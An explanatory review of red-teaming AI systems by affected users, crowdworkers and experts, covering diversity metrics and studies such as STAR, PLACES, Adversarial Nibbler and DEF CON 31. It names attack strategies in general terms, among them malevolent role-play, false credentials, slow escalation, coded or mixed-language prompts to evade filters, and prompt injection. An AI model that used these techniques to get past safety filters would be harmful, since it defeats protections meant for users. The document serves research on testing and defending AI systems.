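# Red-teaming of AI systems by affected users, and the effect of training on the variety of their attacks

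## What affected-user red-teaming is and how attack diversity is measured

Red-teaming is the practice of probing an AI system to bring out harmful or faulty behaviour so that people can record and fix it. The name comes from the US armed forces, which in the 1960s gave it to the group that played the Soviet side in planning exercises. The term later spread to computer security, where it describes people who attack a network to find its weak points. A tester usually attacks a chatbot just by typing messages to it, trying to get an answer that the developer would not want it to give.

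Affected-user red-teaming recruits testers because they use the system or belong to a group its outputs may harm, not for their technical skill. Examples include a sixteen-year-old who tries out a companion chatbot and a Muslim woman who checks an image generator for stereotypes. Two open questions are whether such people find faults that other testers miss, and whether teaching them how to attack makes their attacks more or less varied. Different measures of variety can give opposite answers to the second question.

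### The parts of an exercise

Official definitions of red-teaming are loose. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, called it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues pointed out in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that this definition doesn't specify which flaws count, who takes part besides the developer, or what happens to the findings. They reviewed six publicised exercises, including tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat and OpenAI's GPT-4 and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and found that organisers differed on most of these points.

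The basic parts are much the same everywhere, though. A tester, working under some set of instructions, attacks a target system, which is one version of a model or product with particular settings and safety filters. An attack here means one attempt to bring out a harmful output, whether it takes a single message or a long conversation. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a red-teaming project at Google DeepMind, attacks averaged about sixteen turns.

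Someone then has to decide whether the output was harmful, which can be hard. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of attacks. Some of them did not know how to score a chatbot that agrees to give bomb-making instructions but then produces fictional ones that would not work. Another, a researcher working abroad, could not decide whether questions about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law in his home country. Feffer and colleagues separate "dissentive" risks such as hate speech, where people disagree about what counts, from "consentive" ones such as leaked private data, where they mostly agree.

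The person who judges an attack can be different from the person who carried it out. In STAR, two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale and gave written reasons, and a third person arbitrated when the ratings differed by two or more points. When an attack targeted a demographic group, the standard procedure was to assign annotators from that group. An organiser can therefore bring in affected people as attackers, judges or both, but if a study changes who attacks and who judges at the same time, researchers cannot tell which change made the difference.

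The last step is reporting the results. Organisers published examples of harmful output from only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined. All six revealed problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model.

### Who does the testing

Organisers choose expert red-teamers for their professional knowledge. These are either in-house specialists, who attack systems as employees of the developer, or field experts, usually from outside, who know a subject such as medicine, law or child protection. Crowdworkers sign up through an online platform and do the task for pay. Volunteers take part at a public event, often for a single session. Affected users may join by any of these routes, or through a charity, a school or a community group.

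The categories overlap. A deaf nurse who tests a medical chatbot could belong to two or three of them, and her label shows only why the organisers chose her. The label matters because the time and access that testers get tend to depend on it. Crowdworkers in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the companies reported testing that lasted six or seven months before release. Experts sometimes also got versions of the model without its safety guardrails.

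Language models can also be used as testers, and many of the measures below come from research on these automated attackers. Its results show how a measure behaves, but they are not evidence about people.

Choosing people for who they are raises problems that rarely come up with staff. Participants may be reluctant to type what they would really ask, or to report what they really think or have seen. To encourage candour, organisers may offer anonymity, where nobody can link the data to the person, or confidentiality, where somebody can make the link but promises not to disclose it. For minors, consent usually requires both parental permission, which is a parent's formal agreement, and assent, which is the minor's own agreement.

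### The opening arguments

The case for affected users starts from lived experience, meaning knowledge gained by going through something, such as discrimination, rather than by studying it. Weidinger and colleagues count it as expertise, alongside medical and fact-checking expertise. They expected people to be more familiar with the stereotypes and slurs aimed at their own group, and so to write attacks closer to what a malicious user would type. Outsiders may also fail to recognise a harm when they see it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues mention misgendering, cultural erasure and coded hate speech as harms that people know from experience and that formal testing rarely includes. Their interviewees, all trained in computer science, mostly tested on behalf of a generic user, and the question "risk for whom" tended not to come up.

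Another argument for the same policy concerns legitimacy. Weidinger and colleagues hold that affected communities have a better claim than outsiders to judge offences against themselves. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask who gets to define problematic behaviour, and whether such exercises protect the public or merely use it as a resource. The legitimacy argument would hold even if affected users found no additional faults, so evidence about the faults they find cannot settle it.

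The opposing claim is that testing for severe or technical harms takes knowledge that lay testers lack. A lay tester who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison gas may not be able to tell whether the recipe is dangerous or nonsense. One practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues gave this as a case that needs professionals. Spotting a wrong but plausible drug dose also takes expertise. Some attacks, such as tampering with a model's training data, require technical skill or special access.

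Feffer and colleagues also observe that crowds with little time pursued easy successes, and that more complex risks may have gone untested. This is a fair criticism of those exercises but a weaker criticism of lay testers, because lack of time would produce the same pattern as lack of knowledge. None of the six exercises gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and generous resources, so they don't show what a crowd would do under those conditions.

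The two arguments are largely about different harms, and often about different steps of the work. If a chatbot answers a teenager's questions about self-harm, for example, a clinician knows which advice is dangerous, while a teenager knows how a teenager would ask. The disagreement is over which kind of knowledge is scarcer in a given exercise, and that can vary by harm.

### Attack success rate

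The most common metric in the field is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce a harmful output according to a judge.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the attack success rate depends heavily on how researchers treat repeated tries. If one try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that works only 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. A study that counts a goal as met after any success will therefore report far higher rates than one that scores every try, even with the same system and testers.

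Judging errors also distort the figure. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail on half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. Two groups of testers with equal success rates could likewise appear to differ if the judge more readily recognises harm in the replies that one group tends to provoke.

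The success rate does not measure variety, because it is calculated only from the number of successes and the number of attempts. Replacing every successful attack in a set with a copy of the first one would not change the rate, even though a developer who receives sixty copies of one attack learns about only one fault.

Automated attackers can succeed often without varying their attacks much. *OpenRT* (2026) compared many automated attack methods and found one that succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2 with a diversity score of only 0.17, while another produced widely varied attacks and succeeded 11% of the time. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacking model with a reward only for success. Over three runs, its success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, while the spread of its attacks shrank to about 62% of the starting level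 as it repeated what worked.

### Three measures of diversity

Attack diversity is how widely a set of attacks is spread across harms, strategies and wordings. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) divides diversity in general into three parts: how many types there are, how evenly the items are distributed among them, and how much the types differ. Each of the usual measures captures only part of this.

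The simplest measure of attack diversity is coverage, the share of harm categories that the attacks reach. If an organiser lists ten categories and the attacks touch seven, coverage is 70%. A category counts as reached whether it receives one stray attempt or fifty serious ones. Coverage also grows with the number of attacks, so forty volunteers will usually cover more than ten experts simply because there are more of them. For this reason, *AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated attacks on AI agents, compares attackers only at equal sample size. Coverage doesn't count harms missing from the list, and the main argument for inviting affected users is that they know of harms nobody has listed.

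Researchers can also measure diversity without lists, by comparing text embeddings. A text embedding is a long row of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar rows. Each row can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The cosine distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so it is 0 for arrows that point the same way and 1 for arrows at right angles. Researchers compute this distance for every pair of attacks and take the mean. Tava did this with eight attacks per harmful request, or up to 28 pairs per request.

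The distance is hard to interpret. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that widely spread embeddings don't necessarily mean varied attack styles or kinds of risk. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), for example, one machine attacker framed its requests as a documentary, a screenplay, a training course and a consultancy job, but manual inspection showed that it still relied on a fairly narrow set of strategies. Self-BLEU, which takes less computation, compares only wording by scoring how many short word sequences the attacks share. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) subtracts this score from 1 and reports the result alongside the success rate.

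The third measure is the effective number of strategies. Someone sorts the attacks by strategy, works out the share p that belongs to each, and computes

exp(−Σ p ln p)

where Σ means adding up over all the strategies and ln is the natural logarithm. The sum with its minus sign is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable a draw from the set would be. The exponential turns it back into a count. As van Dam explains, the result is the number of types that an evenly divided set would need in order to be equally diverse.

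Suppose testers make 100 attacks using five strategies, with 80 attacks in one and five in each of the others. The large share contributes 0.80 × ln 0.80 = −0.179 to the sum. Each small one contributes 0.05 × ln 0.05 = −0.150, or −0.599 for all four. The total is −0.778, so the effective number of strategies is exp(0.778), or about 2.2. This means the set is about as diverse as one split evenly between two strategies. If the testers had made 20 attacks of each kind, the sum would be −ln 5 and the effective number exactly 5, although coverage of strategies is five out of five in both cases.

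*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) applies the same measure to about 250 attacks from each of two machine attackers, using a list of 35 strategies. The effective number was 1.9 for the attacker that used a single strategy in 86.3% of its attacks, and 4.6 for the other, which used no strategy in more than 30%.

Some researchers prefer the Gini–Simpson index, the probability that two attacks drawn at random belong to different types. It is 0.35 for the 80/5/5/5/5 split and 0.80 for the even split. *ASPIRE* (2026) reports it together with a rescaled entropy because entropy is more sensitive to rare categories and Gini–Simpson to the dominant one.

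All of these counts depend on how the researcher sorts attacks into strategies. If she treats every kind of role-play as one strategy, the count will be lower than if she distinguishes five kinds. *AutoPI* builds its attacks from a catalogue of techniques and also scores them against that catalogue. To check for circularity, it adds measures that do not use the catalogue, such as embedding distance. Studies of teaching are particularly at risk of the same problem. If a teacher hands out a list of ten strategies and scores everyone's attacks against those ten, the pupils will look varied, and whatever untaught people invented will be classed as "other".

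### One person's variety and the group's

Methodology training means any teaching participants get before or during the task, including a lesson, worked examples, a list of strategies, templates, or even a definition of harm. To measure its effect on diversity, researchers have to choose between within-person diversity, which is the variety of one participant's attacks, and pooled diversity, which is the variety of all participants' attacks taken together.

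Suppose four untrained people each use only one kind of attack. One sets up a role-play, one claims false credentials, one flatters the system, and one escalates slowly from harmless questions. They then all take a lesson that recommends role-play and false credentials, and each person splits their attacks equally between those two.

| | What each person does | Within-person effective number | Pooled effective number |
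|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | One strategy, different for each person | 1 | 4 |
| After the lesson | The same two strategies, used equally | 2 | 2 |

Before the lesson, each person uses one strategy, so p = 1 and, since ln 1 = 0, the effective number is exp(0) = 1. The pool has four equal shares, so its effective number is 4. After the lesson, each person's attacks are split equally between two strategies, and so are the pool's, so both effective numbers are 2. Training has increased the variety of each person's attacks but reduced the variety across the group.

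Ecologists face the same problem with forests, where each plot may hold few species while the whole forest holds many. As van Dam explains, they calculate pooled diversity by multiplying the average diversity within plots by the diversity between them. For the four testers, pooled diversity is 1 × 4 = 4 before the lesson and 2 × 1 = 2 after it. The between-person factor falls from 4 to 1, so after the lesson the four testers together offer no more variety in strategies than any one of them alone.

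From the same data, a researcher could correctly report that training doubled diversity, by publishing only the within-person figure, or that it halved diversity, by publishing only the pooled figure. The pooled figure matters most to a developer who wants a fixed group to find as many faults as possible, while the within-person figure is more useful to a school that wants each pupil to be able to question a chatbot from several angles. Neither figure can replace the other, because training that raises one does not always lower the other. If each of the four people had instead added a second strategy that nobody else used, within-person diversity would still have risen from 1 to 2, but the pool would have grown from 4 to 8.

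Both figures also depend on how many attacks people make. Someone who makes one attack has a within-person diversity of 1 regardless of what they know, so events where each visitor gets a single try cannot show whether teaching broadens the range of attacks each person makes. The within-person figure also requires a record of which attacks came from the same person. A random code is enough to link them without names, but organisers who delete the codes to protect participants can calculate only the pooled figure.

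## Comparisons of affected people, crowdworkers and experts

People who argue for recruiting affected users often conflate three claims: that these users find different harms from other testers, that they find more harms, and that they judge the same output differently. Each claim needs its own comparison. To test whether affected users find more harms, a researcher has to give them and other testers the same system, instructions and time, then count the harms each group finds. To test whether they judge differently, she can have both groups rate the same conversations, regardless of who wrote the attacks.

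Few studies cleanly compare affected people with crowdworkers or experts. The strongest evidence is that affected people judge content differently, at least for hate speech. There are convincing examples of them finding different harms, but no controlled comparison, and there is almost no evidence that they find more harms.

### A crowd with open instructions

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic, provided the first large public record of how crowdworkers attack an AI system. It collected 38,961 attacks from 324 workers in the United States. The workers had loose instructions to make an AI assistant behave badly. They saw a short list of example topics and decided for themselves what was harmful.

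About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused a template, asking for an insulting word for a group and changing the group and the word's first letter each time. Counting the groups mentioned would overstate the variety of these workers' attacks, since they all used the same idea.

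The crowdworkers also missed some kinds of attack. None of them targeted the models' ability to write code, for example. Anthropic's staff, probing informally, found another attack missing from the crowdworkers' data: asking the model to play a malevolent character. Role-play has since become one of the best-known strategies. The staff's knowledge of how the model was trained probably helped, because the attack exploited the model's tendency to be helpful. But the staff, unlike the crowdworkers, weren't paid by the piece, which may also explain the difference, and nobody has separated the two effects.

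Ganguli and colleagues could not check whether a worker's background affected her attacks, because they had collected the data anonymously. They found that people disagreed about what counted as success. When three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. Later work has shown that some of this kind of disagreement depends on who is rating, so it is not all noise.

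### Assigning the harm and the group

Weidinger and colleagues designed STAR partly to correct the uneven spread of attacks in open-ended exercises. For each conversation, a program filled in a template with a rule for the tester to make the chatbot break, a level of aggression (low, medium or high) and a use case, such as looking for information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the template also named a demographic group, using four race labels and three gender labels singly or in pairs such as "Black women". The tester chose only the topic. Because the program drew the combinations at random, the spread of attacks did not depend on what testers found easy or interesting.

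In January 2024, 225 people produced 8,360 conversations this way, and 286 people rated them. Many did both, so there were 313 participants in total, all living in the United States. Weidinger and colleagues paid them for their time, so nobody earned more by rushing. The attacks were spread fairly evenly across the groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, where recruitment fell short. Any design that matches raters to groups can only cover groups whose members the organisers can find.

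No single race or gender label made harmful output significantly more likely, but the combinations of race and gender added explanatory power (p = 0.004 for hate speech and p = 0.016 for stereotypes). The chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. An open-ended exercise, without assigned pairs, would probably have collected too few attacks on each combination to detect these differences.

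Weidinger and colleagues also compared STAR's coverage with that of open-ended exercises. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources: STAR, the Anthropic crowd, the 2023 public event at DEF CON, and chatbot conversations that real users had flagged as undesirable. They computed embeddings, reduced them to a two-dimensional map on which similar conversations lie close together, and divided the map into 20 clusters. Judging the coverage by eye, they concluded that open instructions had not produced broader coverage than assigned ones.

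They gave no diversity score, but they did publish the number of conversations in each cluster. Applying the formula for the effective number of clusters to those counts gives about 9.8 for STAR, 10.7 for the Anthropic crowd and 12.8 for DEF CON. By this measure, STAR was slightly narrower than either, which is unsurprising because it steered many of its testers towards hate speech and stereotypes. Such assignments give organisers control over where the attacks go. The Anthropic crowd drifted towards help with malicious acts and sexual fiction, and the DEF CON visitors towards passwords and personal data, although neither set of organisers had made those the main targets.

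The real users' conversations differ from all three. About 30% of what they flagged fell into a cluster on advice and recommendations, compared with between 0.4% and 1.3% of conversations in the red-teaming exercises. Another 13% concerned software or image analysis, which testers barely touched. Some of this gap is an artefact, because the users could do things that STAR's testers could not, such as upload documents, and a person may flag an answer because it is useless rather than harmful. Even so, ordinary users seem to run into problems in areas that red-teamers rarely test.

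### Judging an attack and making one

STAR also contains the most direct test of whether group membership matters. Members of the targeted group carried out half of the attacks on it, and outsiders carried out the other half. The raters normally belonged to the group too, but Weidinger and colleagues collected some ratings from outsiders for comparison.

| What Weidinger and colleagues compared | Members of the group | Outsiders | p-value |
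|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who saw a broken rule, hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Raters who saw a broken rule, stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Attackers who broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attackers who broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

For the two rules together, members reported a violation in 45% of cases and outsiders in 38% or 39%. (The paper's main text gives 30% for outsiders, which contradicts its own tables.) The difference is modest, and most of it comes from hate speech. In 100 hate-speech conversations, members would report about nine more violations than outsiders. The gap for stereotypes is small enough to be chance.

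Only 17% of the conversations were rated by both members and outsiders, while 59% were rated only by members and 24% only by outsiders. The two groups therefore mostly rated different conversations, and some of the gap between their percentages could come from the conversations rather than the raters.

However, the raters' written reasons make it more plausible that the groups really do judge differently. Members of the group objected more often to indirect allusions and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders were readier to excuse a chatbot that had added a disclaimer, but they were not simply less sensitive, because they objected more often when it let a user's bigoted remark pass without challenge. An organiser who recruits only one kind of rater loses some of these objections, and the loss is larger if the missing raters are the people under attack. Something similar may be true when young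 people read their own generation's slang.

When attacking, however, members broke the assigned rule slightly less often than outsiders and broke any rule at all slightly more often, but neither difference is statistically significant. This comparison is the closest available to a fair test of whether affected people find more harms, and it gives no good reason to think they do.

The study assigned every tester a rule and a group, so it didn't test whether affected people find different attacks from other testers. A Black woman in the study had no chance to show what she would have looked for on her own.

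### Harms that were missing from the list

Image generators have provided better evidence on that question, because pictures contain many cultural details that a model can get wrong. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) ran a public contest to find innocent-looking requests that produce harmful images. A common strategy was to describe harmless red liquids that the model would depict as looking like blood. For each request, the participant saw up to 12 images from several models, picked a harmful one, and recorded the strategy, the type of harm, the group affected and what the image actually showed.

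In the first round, from July to October 2023, 214 people tried the platform and 88 submitted something. Website visits suggest that more than half were in North America and almost none in Africa. Fourteen professional raters checked the submissions, with five rating each one. Quaye and colleagues acknowledge that the raters were probably much less diverse than the contestants. This is a concern given STAR's results, because raters may miss a fault that only members of a particular group would recognise if none of them belongs to that group.

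The organisers then held a second round aimed at sub-Saharan Africa, with events in Ghana and Nigeria. Aroyo and Smith-Loud (2024) report in *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* that 83 of the 111 participants came from 14 countries in the region, and that the round added about 3,000 examples. Only about 3% of the prompts used African languages, but references to local peoples such as the Yoruba and Igbo became more common. Some participants marked a picture of a cat's eye as potentially unsafe because people in their community associate cats with witchcraft, which a tester in California would be unlikely to report. However, the organisers had also set themed challenges, including one on prompts in native languages, so some of the shift reflects what they asked for.

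Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, took the idea much further. The team, led from Google DeepMind, worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab, and chose cities outside the big metropolitan centres. Over 500 people submitted 26,139 prompts paired with harmful images. The team used the same interface as Nibbler, so the two collections can be compared.

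| Measure | Adversarial Nibbler | PLACES |
|---|---|---|
| Unique prompts | 2,396 | about 20,500 |
| People who submitted | 104 | 524 |
| Languages | 21 | 25 to 55 in each region |
| Prompts with a culture-specific term | 74% | 58% |
| Prompts that switch language within a sentence | 42% | 20% |

The results in the last two rows are unexpected. Nibbler had the higher share of cultural references, but many of these were to art, whereas the regional prompts dealt more with food, places, rituals, social life and law. PLACES participants also spread their attacks more evenly over types of harm, strategies and targeted groups. Larger collections tend to contain more languages, and each regional set had about twice as many unique prompts as Nibbler.

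Rastogi and colleagues also mapped the prompts by their embeddings. Some themes, such as violence and professions, appeared in every region, while others appeared in only one. Only 83 prompts occurred in both PLACES and Nibbler. This is weaker evidence of different interests than it seems, because a large part of Nibbler lay well away from everything in PLACES, and most of that part came from a single person. As with the Anthropic crowd, a few busy contributors can shape a dataset, so differences between datasets partly reflect those individuals rather than the populations being compared.

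The descriptions of the harms are more persuasive than the maps. Nibbler's form offered a fixed list of harms, mostly sexual, violent, hateful or stereotyped images, and an "Other" box. Participants in PLACES added comments of their own to about 15% of their submissions, and the researchers sorted these comments into themes with the help of a language model. (They left out Nigeria, where hardly anyone had written any.)

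Many comments concerned broken religious rules, such as forbidden food placed near a deity. A participant in Ghana objected to a man waving with his left hand, which is frowned upon there, and one in Karnataka objected to a child shaking hands with an elder instead of respectfully touching the elder's feet. Other comments described things the models could not draw. The Hindu goddess Saraswati appeared with a guitar in place of her veena, a traditional string instrument. A request for an Ewe surgeon, meaning one from an ethnic group in Ghana, produced a white man operating on a sheep.

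It is unclear how much of this is due to who the participants were. They were all students, and they received a lot of coaching. They attended workshops on AI harms and brainstormed local metaphors that a model might misread. Supervisors gave them daily guidance. The researchers sent weekly feedback, in which they urged the students to draw on their own lives, and monthly examples of novel and repetitive prompts. Nibbler's volunteers had an FAQ and a leaderboard. The two projects differ in nationality, training, payment and supervision all at once. A South Korean study of stereotypes has the same problem, as its participants also had lessons first.

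Coaching could easily explain why the PLACES prompts were spread more evenly, but it explains the content of the unfamiliar harms much less well. For example, nobody at Google taught the students in Cape Coast that Ga fishermen should not fish on a Tuesday. The study therefore supports the claim that affected people find different harms, in that they reported faults for which the standard list had no category. It cannot show how many of these they would have reported without the coaching. Rastogi and colleagues also leave open what a developer should do about a picture of a broken mirror, which is a bad omen in Punjab but an ordinary image elsewhere.

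Their experiment on language is less convincing. They suspected that mixing a local language into an English prompt would help it get past text filters, so they translated the mixed prompts fully into English and ran both versions through two filters. Perspective API flagged 5.3% of the prompts only in English, about a quarter of everything it flagged in English, but it also flagged 5.0% only in the mixed version. ShieldGemma showed a similar pattern, with 2.1% one way and 1.6% the other. The filters treated the two versions inconsistently, but mixing languages didn't make prompts much less likely to be flagged overall.

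### Multiplying human prompts by machine

Collecting prompts from people is slow and expensive, so one response is to have language models generate more prompts from the ones people write. Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) did this with Nibbler's data in *From Seed to Harvest*, using a method called Seed2Harvest.

They chose 1,000 human prompts as seeds, 250 for each of four kinds of harm, taking them from as many participants as possible. They drew seven strategies from the participants' notes, including coded language, vague wording, and swapping one place or demographic group for another. Four language models each wrote five variants of every seed for every strategy. An algorithm kept the four variants that differed most from each batch of 20. This gave 28 new prompts per seed, and 27,650 in total after some refusals. The computation took about 12 hours, compared with months for the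 original contest.

The number of places mentioned rose from 58 to 535, and the Shannon entropy of the places rose from 5.28 to 7.48. Those entropies must be in bits, because 58 places can give at most 4.06 with natural logarithms. The effective number of places, which is 2 raised to the entropy, therefore rose from about 39 to about 179. That is four and a half times as many, from a set nearly 28 times as large.

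The same paper offers a fairer comparison. As a baseline, Quaye and colleagues had the language models write 1,050 prompts from the strategies alone, with no human seeds. These prompts mentioned 130 places, more than the human-written prompts did in a set of almost equal size, and the effective number of places was about 64.

But a prompt can name a place without reflecting any knowledge of what would go wrong there. One of the seven strategies is to replace place names, so the score partly measures whether the models followed instructions. If a person in Accra writes a prompt that depends on a local taboo, a model can change the setting to Lima, but the taboo doesn't apply there. Quaye and colleagues warn that the variants may rely on stereotypes and that the models could repeat the biases of a narrow set of seeds.

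The variants' success is also hard to judge. The share of harmful images, averaged over three automatic image classifiers, rose only from 25% to 26%. One classifier's figure more than doubled, while the figures for the other two fell by about a quarter and a third. Two of the three classifiers look mainly for nudity or sexual content, so they are poorly suited to detecting cultural insults.

A later version, *Bridging the Scale Gap* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2026), reports that expanding three datasets increased their geographic and demographic coverage about twentyfold on average, with attacks about as effective as the human ones. The method looks useful for finding out how widely a fault extends once somebody has discovered it. For example, if an affected user finds that a model draws her profession badly, machines can check for the same fault in how it draws hundreds of other groups.

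### What clinicians contribute

The case for experts ought to be strongest in medicine. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in August 2024 with 46 participants, 18 of them from clinical backgrounds. The organisers formed 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert, and gave them about two hours with four language models. Participants were to ask questions a well-meaning clinician might ask, not try to trick the models, and to report answers that could hurt a patient.

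The groups reported 32 such prompts. In one, somebody uploaded the same X-ray of a badly curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o described a significant improvement. In another, a model had to choose between two patients for a liver transplant. It had a severity score for only one of them, so it assumed the other's was lower when it ranked them. In a third, a model recommended a knee replacement for a woman whose symptoms suggested sciatica or an inflamed bursa.

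Finding these faults takes different amounts of expertise. Anyone can see that two identical X-rays show no improvement, though it may take someone who works with X-rays to think of the test. A careful lay reader could notice the missing liver score. Spotting the fault in the knee recommendation takes a clinician, because it would look sensible to most people, including most patients.

The workshop can't show how many of the 32 faults other testers would have missed, because every group had a clinician. It also can't provide a failure rate, because participants recorded harmful answers but not adequate ones. When the organisers repeated all the prompts two to four months later, some faults had disappeared, even from the model that had first produced them.

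*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger exercise that also combined clinical and technical participants. About 20% of the responses were inappropriate, according to the review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, and invented information accounted for about half of those. These studies don't compare groups of participants, but an event with separate expert and public rounds, such as Singapore's, comes closer to doing so.

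The clinical workshop is also not evidence that experts do better than users, because the clinicians were both. They tested tools that clinicians use, with questions from their own working day. The organisers built the exercise around this overlap by asking each group to start from a clinician's actual workflow.

Professional training may be less reliable for recognising harm when the user is a patient. *MHSafeEval* (2026) examines harm in counselling conversations with chatbots. The cases on which its annotators agreed least contain no openly unsafe statement. In these, the chatbot sounds empathetic while confirming a false belief, shifting blame onto the client or making her doubt her own perception. *MHSafeEval* suggests that even trained clinicians may overlook such harms. However, low agreement doesn't establish who was right, and finding out whether clients notice what clinicians miss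 would require ratings from clients.

### How far professional testers are from users

Outside research projects, red-teamers are often junior workers rather than affected users or eminent specialists. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with those who do. Their average age was 26, two were women, and more than half had under a year of experience. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. In another organisation, the whole red team consisted of part-time interns.

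Testers rarely took users into account in their work. Some said they tried to take the user's perspective, but when Ren and colleagues asked whom they were protecting, their answers included people who believe things easily, teenagers, and "only consumers" of the company's platform. One tester of a government chatbot worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive words, writing prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. Such a test would miss any harm that doesn't involve a listed word.

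One company recruited users, but it picked them for their aggressiveness and trained them to cause disruption alongside the professionals. This may imitate attackers well, but it uses very little of the knowledge that affected users are supposed to have.

Some obstacles would remain no matter who did the testing. Red-teaming usually started after the product was finished, when any serious finding meant expensive changes. One tester's boss hinted that the defenders ought to win. Another tester's team reached the internal controls of a weather-prediction system, and managers ordered the team to stop. An engineer at an e-commerce company said it aimed to be the second least compliant firm in the industry, since regulators would go after the worst. These seventeen interviews suggest that inviting affected users will achieve little in an organisation that doesn't want to hear about faults, but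 many were arranged through personal contacts, and they can't establish how common these problems are.

The interviews also include a case in which experts stood in for users and misjudged how they would react. A company building a therapy chatbot asked psychologists to guide its training. The questionnaires psychologists normally use were sound, but they often left users confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot gave them, and long ones made some users anxious or unwilling to continue. The company had to shorten the questionnaires.

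## Published results from public red-teaming events

Public red-teaming events invite people from outside AI companies to attack AI systems for a limited time, usually in competition for points or prizes. Organisers often publish how many people took part and how many faults they found. But events differ in what they count as an attempt or a success, so the figures are easy to misread.

### DEF CON 31: twenty-one tasks in fifty minutes

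The largest such event up to that time took place in August 2023 at DEF CON 31, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The AI Village, which runs AI activities at DEF CON, organised it with the non-profits Humane Intelligence and SeedAI. Eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, supplied language models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states.

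*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, which is less than two and a half minutes per task. Some tasks were security puzzles, such as extracting a hidden credit card number. Others involved getting a model to produce bad arithmetic, false claims about the law, stereotypes, or excuses for human rights violations.

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report that 2,244 people exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in 17,469 conversations. Contestants submitted a conversation for grading when they thought it had met a task's goal. They submitted 6,384, and graders accepted 2,702. (ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gives 2,702 as the number of submissions, but it is the number accepted.)

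Graders therefore accepted about 42% of submissions. (The slides give 45%, which doesn't match their own totals.) Accepted submissions made up only 15% of all conversations. ITPro Today reports success rates for single tasks of 76% for faulty maths, 61% for geographic misinformation and 45% for legal misinformation. These rates are shares of submissions, so they leave out every conversation that a contestant gave up on and overstate how often attempts succeeded.

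Contestants spread their conversations widely over the 21 tasks. The effective number of tasks, calculated from the conversations per task, was about 18. The credit card task was the most popular, with 2,350 conversations. Only 414 went to finding harms that appear in another language but not in English, and 191 to finding answers that treat a minority and a majority group inconsistently. Lived experience might have helped most with tasks like these. Their low totals could be due to difficulty, the points on offer or the interests of people who attend a hacker conference. The slides don't separate the students' results from everyone else's, so they don't show whether the students chose different tasks.

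Accepted submissions were spread more evenly across participants here than in the Anthropic crowd's data, which a few busy workers dominated. The short sessions probably contributed to this. The average contestant had 1.2 accepted submissions, and the winner had 21. The top three, who each won a graphics card worth $4,500, together had 58, or 2% of the total.

The rules limited what could count as a fault. In five of the tasks, all on false or defamatory information, graders had to be able to check the claim on Wikipedia. That made grading quicker, but it would exclude a false statement about a small community whose history Wikipedia doesn't cover. The list may also have limited what testers looked for. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that testers with a list of known harms tend to fall back on it, even when organisers encourage them to look further.

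The organisers also gave out a handout on prompt injections, meaning text that tries to override a model's instructions. One task asked contestants to copy a known injection and drew 643 conversations. Another ruled out the techniques on the handout and drew 678, so contestants were about as willing to look for something new as to copy. But everybody had access to the same handout, so the event can't show how it affected the variety of attacks on the other tasks.

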